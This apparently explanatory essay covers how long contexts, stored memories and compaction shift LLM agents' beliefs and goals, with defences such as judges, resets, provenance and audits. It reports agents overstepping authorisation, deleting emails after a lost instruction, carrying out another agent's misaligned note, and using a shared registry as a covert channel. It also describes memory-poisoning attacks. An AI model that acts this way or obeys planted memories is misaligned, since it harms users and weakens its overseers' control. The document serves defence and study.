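An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after giving them something to do, and recorded how often their answers changed. They also measured behaviour by having the models choose between actions or tools that implied one view or the other. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant would imply support for veganism. GPT-5 mini judged which view each choice implied.

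In the debates, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds. The questions were moral dilemmas and borderline requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the reading task, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words. In the research task, they searched the web on the same topics and wrote a report. The table gives the percentage of answers and of actions that changed.

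| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
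| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

GPT-5 shifted four times as much after debate as after reading, but debate itself may not explain the difference, because the debates were about ethics and safety and the reading was about politics. The researchers also chose safety questions on which models disagreed, and a model's answers to such questions may be unsettled to begin with.

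Some answers would have changed anyway, because models sample their answers. If a model gives its usual answer with probability $p$, two independent askings disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

If a model picks one of two options with probability $p=0.93$, two independent answers will differ 13% of the time, which is about the size of GPT-5's shift after reading. The main results don't include a control in which the models answered twice, but the research column partly serves as one. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to the same political questions after research, so those answers were probably quite stable, and most of the 13.5% shift must come from the reading. Grok 4's answers changed 16 points more after reading than after research. Answers also moved toward the political leaning of the texts, which random variation wouldn't cause.

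For five of the six models, the share of actions that changed after reading was within three points of the share that changed after research, even though answers moved much more after reading in several cases. The changes in actions could be mostly random variation in which tool a model picks or in how the judge interpreted the choice, which weakens the claim that reading changes behaviour. The debate figures for actions are higher, but there is no comparable column to check them against.

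A change of answer that isn't random may still be justified. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the borderline requests, which tended to convince the other model that they might be harmful. If GPT-5 then also declined, it may have learned that the request was harmful. The researchers counted every switch as a shift, whichever answer was better.

A comparison of persuasion techniques suggests that agreeableness also played a part. One model tried to persuade another with facts, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, or the opinions of high-status people. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when given facts and 64.4% when given high-status opinions. DeepSeek V3.1 changed more answers in response to high-status opinions (42.2%) than to facts (37.8%). A model that weighed reasons should have responded much more to facts than to high-status opinions. These results look more like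 models yielding to persistence, though GPT-5's stronger response to facts suggests that content had some effect.

To test whether the reading changed opinions through its arguments, the researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question. Across three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the full texts, and in 83% to 90% of cases with 10 to 200 sentences blanked out. If the arguments about gun control had changed the model's view on gun control, removing them should have made more difference. Grok 4 seems to have picked up the general outlook of the texts, though the search for related sentences could have missed arguments that were worded differently.

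*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) adds a control that the earlier debates lacked, comparing groups of models that debate with groups whose members only reconsider their own answers. When most of a group started with the wrong answer, debate ended with everyone agreeing on it 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama models. Without any communication, this still happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama. So over half of the apparent persuasion in such debates would have happened without communication.

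Debate can also change participants' positions much less than it did in the study by Geng and colleagues. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), participants kept the option they started with 92% to 97% of the time. When one participant had instructions to oppose every message, Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its earlier position fell from 6.76 to 5.54, but the probability of its original answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The questions and models differ, so this doesn't refute the 54.7% figure, but it makes that figure a poor guide to models in general.

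### How small pieces of evidence add up

One simple explanation fits many of these results. A language model has learned from its training text how many kinds of people behave, including brokers who quote what the law requires and brokers who quote whatever keeps customers happy. The model infers from its context which kind it is supposed to be. The instruction is strong evidence that it should be the law-abiding broker, while each past low quote is weak evidence that it should be the other kind.

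Bayes' rule says how to combine the two. Suppose the instruction leaves the model with odds of 1 to 1,000 for the low-quoting disposition, and each item in the context is 1.5 times as likely to appear if that disposition is the right one. Odds multiply, so their logarithms add. After $n$ independent items,

$$\log(\text{odds}) = \log\frac{1}{1000}+n\log 1.5$$

The odds are even when $n=\log 1000/\log 1.5$, which is about 17.

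| Low quotes in the context | Odds for the low-quoting disposition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| 17 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 25 | 25 | 96% |

An agent that follows these numbers looks safe for a long time and then changes quickly. After ten low quotes, the log odds have moved more than halfway to even, but the broker would see only about one wrong answer in eighteen. Clearer instructions that improved the starting odds from 1,000:1 to 1,000,000:1 would only double the number of items needed to reach even odds, to about 34.

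The account explains why the newer models could resist pressure for 30 quarters and still adopt GPT-4o mini's drift. A model's own correct trades are also evidence for the goal it was given. With the same made-up numbers, 30 correct trades would raise the odds for the instructed goal to about 190 million to 1, while inheriting 30 wrong trades would make the odds about 190 to 1 for the other goal. The account also explains why filler had so little effect on drift, since a repeated token is equally likely under either disposition and doesn't change the odds. It doesn't by itself explain why most models recovered so well in the emergency room.

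Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether real models add up evidence like this. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered yes-or-no questions as a psychopath, a narcissist or another character would. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. The best description was

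$$\log(\text{odds}) = b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of exchanges, $b$ is the model's starting position, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. The curve stayed low, rose steeply and levelled off, as in the table. Predictions on data left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, on average over five characters.

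Because of $\alpha$, the figure of 17 is too low for such a model. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, it would take about 290 low quotes to reach even odds. With a discount, the first few examples also have the largest effect, so drift could appear early and then grow slowly.

Bigelow and colleagues could also shift the curve by adding a vector for the character to the model's internal activations. This changed $b$ but not the effect of the examples, so the model needed fewer or more examples to reach the tipping point. Their formula predicted the tipping points with a correlation of 0.97. But they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on answers to simple questions, and they fitted the formula to averages. It is unknown whether a much larger agent with tools follows the same curve.

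Bayes' rule also requires the items to be independent. If one importer sends the same complaint 17 times in different words, the broker should count it roughly once. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased copies of a document often moved models nearly as far as separate documents did. This fits the earlier finding that repeating a table could outweigh the authority of its source. Models also held on to their initial belief more when the supporting evidence came first. So a model may need more than 17 independent items to shift, yet shift just as far after seeing one item rephrased many times.

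Researchers can follow the process before it shows in behaviour by measuring it on a logarithmic scale. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this for scientific hypotheses, using decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a change in odds. It measures change from the model's initial belief, so the value is zero before the model has read anything. In the customs example, the agent starts 30 decibans from even odds and each low quote moves it 1.8 decibans closer, so the broker would see a steady shift from the first low quote. But she needs the model's probabilities to measure it. If her provider doesn't supply them, she would have to run the same question thousands of times to tell a wrong-answer rate of 0.1% from one of 0.8%.

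### Which findings hold for models released in 2026?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trading test on models released since spring 2026, but other tests cover parts of it.

Length alone has also had little effect on agents' goals in much longer runs. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 build 3D browser games from written specifications. Runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the longest took 14,407 calls and 2.13 billion tokens. The development logs showed that the agents rarely lost track of the goal, though even the best scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game met its specification. The agents were not given arguments for a different goal, so these runs provide little evidence about whether pressure would shift their goals.

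Long sessions change how models talk. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of real programming sessions at various points and used the copies to ask models unrelated questions, such as what their favourite programming language was. Models that would normally deny having preferences often named a favourite. Replies were scored from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the model's usual manner, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

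This shift usually appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily, so it isn't the slow build-up that the 17-item calculation describes, though giving later examples much less weight could produce something similar. In nearly all the models measured, one short exchange with a reminder of the usual manner restored that manner, but control exchanges suggest that almost any such interruption may help. The agents used tools more accurately with the long session than without it, probably because the session contained useful information about the task. An agent that says it likes Python hasn't changed its goal, and these results don't show that its goal is less stable.

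Agents can exceed their authorisation even when nobody gives them a competing goal. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 57% of runs. Among tasks where a model overstepped at least once in four attempts, it did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts on average, which is too consistent to be sampling chance. But an agent that consistently oversteps from the start has a different problem from one whose behaviour gradually changes as context accumulates.

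The best-supported finding is that clear instructions matter. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm whose agent, a DeepSeek model, emailed clients while a manager kept pressing it to reach more people. One version of the system prompt named the three conditions a recipient had to meet, while the other said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting. The agent with the vague prompt wrote to ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it contacted 220 people when only 14 were eligible. With the conditions stated, the agent wrote to ineligible people in two or four of 15 runs (Voroshilov gives both figures).

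Even then, in all 15 runs the agent searched for too wide a list of recipients. It usually went no further, so a broker who checked only the sent emails would have missed how close it came to emailing too many people. The study is a preprint by one researcher and uses an invented firm. The agent with the vague prompt was never given the conditions, so it can't have drifted from them, and its failures may come from a poor instruction rather than a change of goal.

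It is still unclear whether the newest models pick up goal drift from another agent's record. The broker could test this on her own agent before she switches models. She could give the new model a file in which the old one quoted low figures, ask it for the next quote a few hundred times, and repeat this with a file of correct quotes. She should also run the correct file a second time, because the difference between the two identical runs would show how much of the gap is chance.

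## Do stored memories make a shift last, and can a reset undo it?

If the customs agent starts quoting low figures during one long conversation, the habit ends with the conversation. But a saved note such as "Importers come back after they hear a low figure" carries the habit into later sessions and into every copy of the agent that shares the memory store, including copies whose own conversations would never have led them to quote low figures.

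The trading experiments applied pressure only within a single run. With the weights frozen, other researchers have let agents collect memories over many tasks and then measured how the agents behaved.

### Unsafe behaviour from ordinary experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming problems and had it condense what worked into written strategies. They then asked it for harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its context. Without them the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and with them it refused 54.4%. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (In the remaining quarter, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.)

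Another of their experiments is closer to the customs agent. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Leading models of 2025 often repeated highly rated actions even when doing so hurt the user or the business, and several did this in more than 60% of cases. In one case, calm reassurance had earned good ratings, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the history, no model did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage this behavior, so 60% is not an estimate for everyday use.

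In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent handled ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

Memories also make the context longer, which could itself cause a shift. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience only from harmless web tasks and household chores, then received harmful requests. In the control condition, they removed the memories and padded the instructions to the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

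| Model | Web: no memory | Web: memory | Web: padding | Household: no memory | Household: memory | Household: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

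Memories raised the figure for every model on both tests, while padding mostly left it near its starting value. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe and found that most of the memories explained how to complete a task but included nothing about when to stop. Part of the rise reflects better skills, though. In 18% to 39% of the flipped household cases, the memory had mainly taught the agent the right output format, and the agent had looked safe earlier only because its commands failed.

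The rates rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), warns of a slower process in which a 1% loss per round, too small for any single check to catch, compounds to about 40% after 50 rounds (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). That figure is calculated rather than measured, and in both experiments much of the damage came quickly.

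Zhao and colleagues also tried storing memories of refusals. These limited how many harmful requests succeeded, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. A customs agent with many notes about attempted fraud might start turning away honest importers.

### Profiles that make an agent agree

Many assistants keep a profile of each user, which can lead them to tell users what they already believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. For example, if an importer's profile says that she considers bicycle helmets exempt from duty as safety equipment, the agent might agree with her when she asks what she will owe.

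*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared how stored profiles and users' past conversations affect models' agreement with users. With profiles, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. With past conversations, it rose by only 12%, 2% and 4%, respectively. Llama 4 Scout's agreement instead rose by 25% with conversations and did not change significantly with profiles. Agreement generally rose, except in GPT 5.1. Artificial conversations also increased agreement in some models, so part of the effect may come from having any extra context.

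*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and also found more sycophancy with a memory system than with the plain chat history. Extracting memories from conversations accounted for a substantial part of the increase. One plausible reason is that extraction removes the surrounding discussion. For example, "She asked whether helmets were exempt, and the agent told her they weren't" can become "Thinks helmets are exempt".

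*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of profile entry that encourage agreement: a stated belief, a preference tied to the user's identity, and a claim to expertise. An agent might therefore correct an importer less than it should if her profile mentions that she used to be a customs officer.

The broker won't see any of this if she tests the agent without profiles. She could borrow the design of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), in which a model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a very different person. If someone else's profile raises agreement as much as the user's own, deleting the importer's belief about helmets won't solve the problem.

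### What a summary leaves out

When a session nears the limit of its context, most harnesses have a model summarise it, discard the original and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the basic difficulty in one line, where $C$ is the summarising step and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two histories:

$$C(H_1)=C(H_2),\qquad H_1\neq H_2$$

Suppose one importer told the agent not to file until she had confirmed the value, and another gave no such instruction. If both summaries read "prepare the helmet declaration", the agent can't tell from them which importer wanted to confirm the value first.

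In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 made-up facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 60%. The 60% comes from a single run, and the true loss is probably higher. The summary had room for only 1.5 characters per fact, and when Zahn and Chana repeated the test with four models, none answered more than 5% correctly even at a milder, twentyfold compression.

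Zahn and Chana also tested 20 project rules that departed from usual practice, such as a limit of seven retries where three is normal. Each rule was mentioned once in an 88-turn conversation. On average over five runs, 91% of the rules remained after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. When the model lacked a fact, it had said so, but when it lost a rule, it kept working and went back to the usual practice without comment. Zahn and Chana are promoting their own storage system as the solution, but other groups have found similar losses.

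*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was instructed to suggest emails for deletion but do nothing until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

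Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the summarising models were open, and two of the three main test sets joined separate conversations together, which probably made a single instruction easier to lose. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of 44 real programming sessions kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

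Salle and colleagues also gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out 0.5 rules on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.7. Agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in the context. Changing how often the agents summarised their context hardly affected the scores of the two models with the largest contexts, so a broker who only checks whether declarations get filed could miss such a loss. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so this experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

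### Can a rare disposition spread through notes?

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how an agent's notes could gradually change its goals with no outsider involved. In its example, an AI system sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. In most sessions little comes of this, but occasionally the system leaves a note to make later instances care about it too. An agent has reason to influence later sessions only if it cares about something beyond the current task. The accumulated notes would therefore tend to favour long-term values, many of which Redwood Research argues are dangerous.

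Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the customs agent runs 10,000 sessions a year and independently decides to quote low in one session in 1,000. Without memory, this gives about 10 bad sessions. Now suppose that in the first of them, around session 1,000, the agent leaves a note that it reads in every later session and acts on in a fifth of them. This would add about 1,800 bad sessions. Tests before launch would probably miss the problem because the agent rarely quoted low then, and the broker couldn't afford to simulate a year of note-taking.

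Redwood Research called the risk "currently speculative". It knew of no clear example and was unsure whether such values would spread through a memory bank, shared documents or continued training.

The nearest test since then is *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave one agent a system prompt that made it misaligned, in a situation where it couldn't act on its goal. A second agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, then read the first agent's memory in a situation where it could act on that goal. In one scenario, the first agent wrongly regards a folder of documentation as a security risk but has no permission to delete files, so it leaves a note. The second agent has that permission and deletes the folder, which is the team's only copy of the documentation.

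Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent carried out the first agent's goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% when the prompt had described only that agent's values and character. It never did so when both agents had ordinary prompts. The 18% rate varied by model, from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers also inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially during those sessions, the note stayed almost as effective as at the start. The three exceptions were the most harmful scenarios in this part of the study, and in one of them a later session recorded a warning that the note was malicious.

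This supports only part of the hypothesis. Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, so the 18% doesn't measure how often an agent would develop such a goal by itself. The main test ended when the second agent acted, so it doesn't show whether that agent would write further notes and make the disposition more common. Das and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in separate evaluation runs used an internal package registry as a message board and built on each other's notes. This shows that agents can create a communication channel for themselves, but it isn't an example of a rare value spreading, because those agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks.

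### What a reset restores and what it costs

Emptying the store brings back the agent the broker tested, so how often she should do it depends on how much experience she is willing to lose. Let $p$ be the probability that a session goes wrong by itself and leaves a note, $a$ the share of later sessions that act on the note, and $N$ the number of sessions between resets. The share of sessions with low quotes is then roughly

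$$p+a\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-pN}}{pN}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the average share of each period that comes after the first bad note. With $p=0.001$ and $a=0.2$, as before, the results are:

| Reset every | Sessions with low quotes | Earlier sessions the agent can learn from, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 0.2% | 5 |
| 100 sessions | 1.1% | 50 |
| 1,000 sessions | 7.5% | 500 |
| Never, over 10,000 sessions | 18% | 5,000 |

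The broker can lose less by deleting only what the agent wrote and keeping the official notices. The agent would still know the 8% rate but would lose lessons such as asking for a certificate of origin. Restoring an older copy of the memory store works only if she knows when the trouble began. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, the logs pointed to a single refund, but a gradual shift would leave no single event to find.

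A reset doesn't help for long if the same experiences produce the same notes again. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, memories of harmless tasks were enough to make agents less safe, and most of the effect came early. Resetting the memory often enough to prevent this would leave the agent with little useful experience.

A reset also leaves anything outside the memory store unchanged. Redwood Research counts shared code and workplace chat as forms of long-term memory, and the customs agent may read old emails and case files too. Das and colleagues found that screening notes before storage and removing the memory tool each reduced the spread but did not stop it completely. A reset can't recall quotes already sent, and an importer may well bring up the €2,000 it was quoted last time.

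### Fresh judges, separate stores and votes

A judge is a second copy of the model that checks the agent's answers without access to the agent's memory. Redwood Research suggests such a monitor. The agent keeps everything it has learned, and its notes can't influence the judge. A judge that has the tariff, the importer's question and the answer of €2,000 can work out that the correct figure is €3,200.

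Redwood Research acknowledges that a judge may not recognise a bad action without the context behind it. But a judge that reads the agent's whole record is no longer independent. As a compromise, the broker could let the judge read official notices and the importer's documents but not the agent's notes. This would work for most duty questions, though not where a legitimate lesson exists only in those notes. The judge would also miss any fault in the weights, which it shares with the agent.

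Redwood Research also proposes several independent stores. If the broker divides the 10,000 sessions among ten stores, each bad note can affect only the sessions that use its store. By the formula above, low quotes would fall from 18% to 7.5% of sessions even without resets. But each copy would learn from only a tenth of the experience, and a mistake corrected in one store could still happen in the other nine. If importers everywhere rewarded low quotes, all ten stores would drift the same way.

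Copies of an agent with separate memory stores can vote on an answer. Suppose five copies with different histories answer the same question, and each has a 20% chance of quoting low. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five quote low only 5.8% of the time. If half of the 20% comes from a cause that affects all five at once, this rises to 11%. Voting costs five times as much as asking one copy, and it can discard new knowledge. If only one store contains a new ruling, the other four copies will outvote the correct one, so all the copies should share the official notices.

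Voting also makes things worse when most copies are wrong. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, an automatic process redesigned a coding system to make three independent attempts and then combine them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, and a refusal usually has little detail. A simple majority vote wouldn't have solved this, because if each of three independent attempts has a 36.3% chance of refusal, at least two refuse only about 30% of the time.

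### A goal text the agent cannot edit

The broker's harness can send the same goal at the start of every context and prevent the agent from changing it. This preserves the wording and discards nothing the agent has learned. It can also protect instructions that would otherwise disappear in a summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any standing instructions into a separate list, and attach the list to each summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. (The test offered two options each time, so 54% is barely better than guessing.)

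A list like this may go out of date. If an importer says "don't file until I confirm" and later confirms, the instruction no longer applies, but a system that only adds entries would keep it. An agent can also fail to follow an instruction that still applies. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction, the email agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary had sometimes recast the job as deleting emails, which conflicted with the repeated instruction.

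Notes can compete with a protected goal in the same way, as when the old files changed how the enforcement agent read "the duty they owe". Shao and colleagues tried telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. In the 40 cases with tempting histories, unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its 99.4% without memories.

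## How can a growing memory store be governed and audited?

Neither a reset nor a protected goal text keeps bad notes out of the store, so the broker also has to control what goes in and check what is already there. Her tests of the frozen model don't cover the store, which can grow quickly. At 50 records a day, the customs agent would add about 9,000 in its first six months.

### Who can write to the store?

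The broker's staff add official notices and correct old records. Importers add to the store whenever they describe their goods or ask the agent to remember something. The agent writes its own lessons and summaries, and other companies' agents, such as a freight forwarder's, may send messages that it saves. The largest group of writers is everyone whose web page, email or attachment the agent reads. They have no account with the broker, but the agent may save a summary of what it read, and that summary will look like the agent's own note.

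Some of these people will be wrong, and a few will lie. Companies already try to plant self-serving records in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) found over 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions were meant to make a visitor's AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The figures count attempts and don't show how many assistants complied. According to The Decoder, Microsoft advises users to review their assistants' saved memories regularly and delete suspect ones.

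Cisco's researchers found a more serious weakness, which they called MemoryTrap, in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. An ordinary step in setting up a downloaded project could put hostile instructions into the agent's persistent memory, where they affected later sessions in other projects and survived a reboot. After Cisco reported this, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by one of the Cisco researchers behind the finding, calls this the right fix for that path but warns that other tools may trust their memories just as readily.

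OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, released a list for AI agents in December 2025 that includes an entry on memory and context poisoning (OWASP, 2025). In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). The guidance counts memory as an additional point of attack and recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Mondaq, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*), which arguably excludes customs declarations.

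### Provenance, permissions and review

An auditor can trace a false record only if the store includes its provenance, meaning who or what wrote the record, when, from which source, and what else the agent had in its context at the time. The provenance of the 8% helmet record is a clerk, a date and the government notice. For a lesson the agent wrote after a conversation, the provenance is the conversation and every record the agent retrieved then.

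Software can also sign each record cryptographically, which proves who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. This doesn't prove that the record is true. As *MemLineage* (2026) points out, a properly signed entry may contain something the writer never meant to endorse. Suppose the customs agent reads a supplier's brochure in one session and saves a summary, then finds only the summary in a later session. A cautious rule would give each new record $d$ the lowest trust level among all the items $P(d)$ that the agent had in its context when it wrote the record:

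$$T(d)=\min_{p\in P(d)}T(p)$$

The summary then has the same low trust as the brochure, and so does anything the agent writes from the summary. MemLineage takes a similar approach. The agent can still recall the summary, but the system refuses sensitive actions based on it.

The broker can also limit what each writer may add. Facts, procedures and goals need separate permissions because a wrong fact usually affects one product, while a wrong procedure or goal can affect every answer. She might choose these:

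| Writer | Facts | Procedures | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's staff | Yes | Yes, after a colleague has checked them | Only the broker herself |
| Importers | About their own shipments | No | No |
| The agent | Yes, marked as its own conclusions | Drafts for review | No |
| Other companies' agents | About shipments they handle | No | No |
| Web pages and emails | Only after a check against an official source | No | No |

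The software has to enforce these limits, because models don't reliably keep to a limit stated only in the prompt. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) told two models with 7 billion weights to list patients' medications from hospital records, using only pharmacy documents. When Chu added another kind of document that named an extra drug, one model listed that drug for up to 4 of 20 patients and the other for up to 2, depending on how the system stored the records. Chu also cites EAL-Bench (2026), where errors in recorded permissions could give an agent authority nobody had granted, even without an attacker. The customs agent could make the same mistake if an importer let it file once without her confirmation and it recorded this as a standing permission.

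Even after records are sorted into facts, procedures and goals, someone still has to read them. A note such as "Importers come back after they hear a low figure" would pass as a fact but could still shift the agent's goal. At a minute per record, a clerk can review 50 records a day in 50 minutes, but an office with 2,000 records a day would need 33 hours of review. That office could have people review every procedure and a sample of the facts, and leave the rest to software. For example, OWASP's open-source Agent Memory Guard checks every read and write against automatic detectors and the operator's own rules, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. Tests by Das and colleagues suggest that such screening reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

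### Snapshots and test questions

Many agents only add to their memory or overwrite it, which makes a bad update hard to undo. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps dated snapshots of the whole store and a history of each item, so an operator can restore a version by giving its number or describing the state she wants. Rollback also appears in official standards. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies that run agents to have ways of stopping them and restoring "the last known safe state".

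Versioning depends on linking each new entry to the right old one, and in some memory systems a language model chooses the links. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) warns that these links have no audit trail, so one wrong link silently corrupts the history.

The broker can also test the agent as it changes by running a fixed set of questions with known answers against every snapshot. As long as the weights and the harness are unchanged, any difference in scores too large to be sampling chance must come from the store. She should run the tests on a copy of the agent that can't save anything, or the agent will store notes about the test questions and do better on them than on real ones.

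A fixed set of questions finds broad changes much more easily than narrow ones. If a fault affects a share $s$ of possible questions, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen test questions touches it is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

A test of 200 questions will almost certainly reveal a habit of quoting low to a fifth of importers. It has only an 18% chance of revealing a false record about one product in a thousand, and the broker would need about 2,300 questions to raise that chance to 90%. She could catch more of these narrow faults by adding a question for each record that has changed since the last snapshot, with the correct answer taken from an official source.

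Once a test question fails, the snapshots can show when the fault began. Suppose the helmet question gets the right answer with January's snapshot and the wrong one with June's. She tests the snapshot halfway between them to see which half contains the change, then repeats this on that half until she finds the day. With 180 daily snapshots, this takes at most eight rounds, as long as the fault has persisted since it began. Because the model's answers vary, she should ask the question several times in each round. Each snapshot also has to include the search software and its settings, since a different search of the same records can produce different answers.

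### A false exemption, traced

Suppose that in May a supplier emails the broker's office that children's helmets are exempt from duty as safety equipment. No such exemption exists, and the duty is 8%. The agent reads the email and saves the claim to memory. In July, customs officers ask for proof of the exemption listed on a declaration the agent filed, and the broker asks an auditor to find out what happened.

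The log of the agent's answers shows that on 12 June it quoted an importer €0 for a €40,000 shipment of children's helmets, with record 2 in its context. The provenance of record 2 leads back to the supplier's email. From there the auditor follows the links forward to everything the agent wrote from the email, directly or indirectly:

| Record | Date | Text | Written from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May | Supplier's email: "Children's helmets are exempt from duty as safety equipment" | |
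| 2 | 4 May | "Children's bicycle helmets: 0%" | Record 1 |
| 3 | 31 May | In a monthly summary: "Safety goods for children enter duty-free" | Record 2 and 60 others |
| 4 | 10 June | Procedure: "For children's safety goods, quote 0%" | Record 3 |
| 5 | 12 June | Customer note: "Her helmets come in duty-free" | The conversation of 12 June |

The auditor then searches the log for answers that had any of these records in their context and finds two quotes and one filed declaration. The second quote was for €10,000 of children's life jackets. The supplier never mentioned these, and their duty is 5%, so the agent should have quoted €500 instead of €0. To check that the records caused the wrong answers, the auditor reruns both questions on the June snapshot with and without the five records. The agent answers €0 to both questions with the records, and €3,200 and €500 without them.

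If the broker deleted only the supplier's email, the next importer with children's helmets would still get €0 because of record 2. If she also deleted record 2, record 4 could produce the same answer, and a search for "helmet" wouldn't find record 4 because it never mentions helmets.

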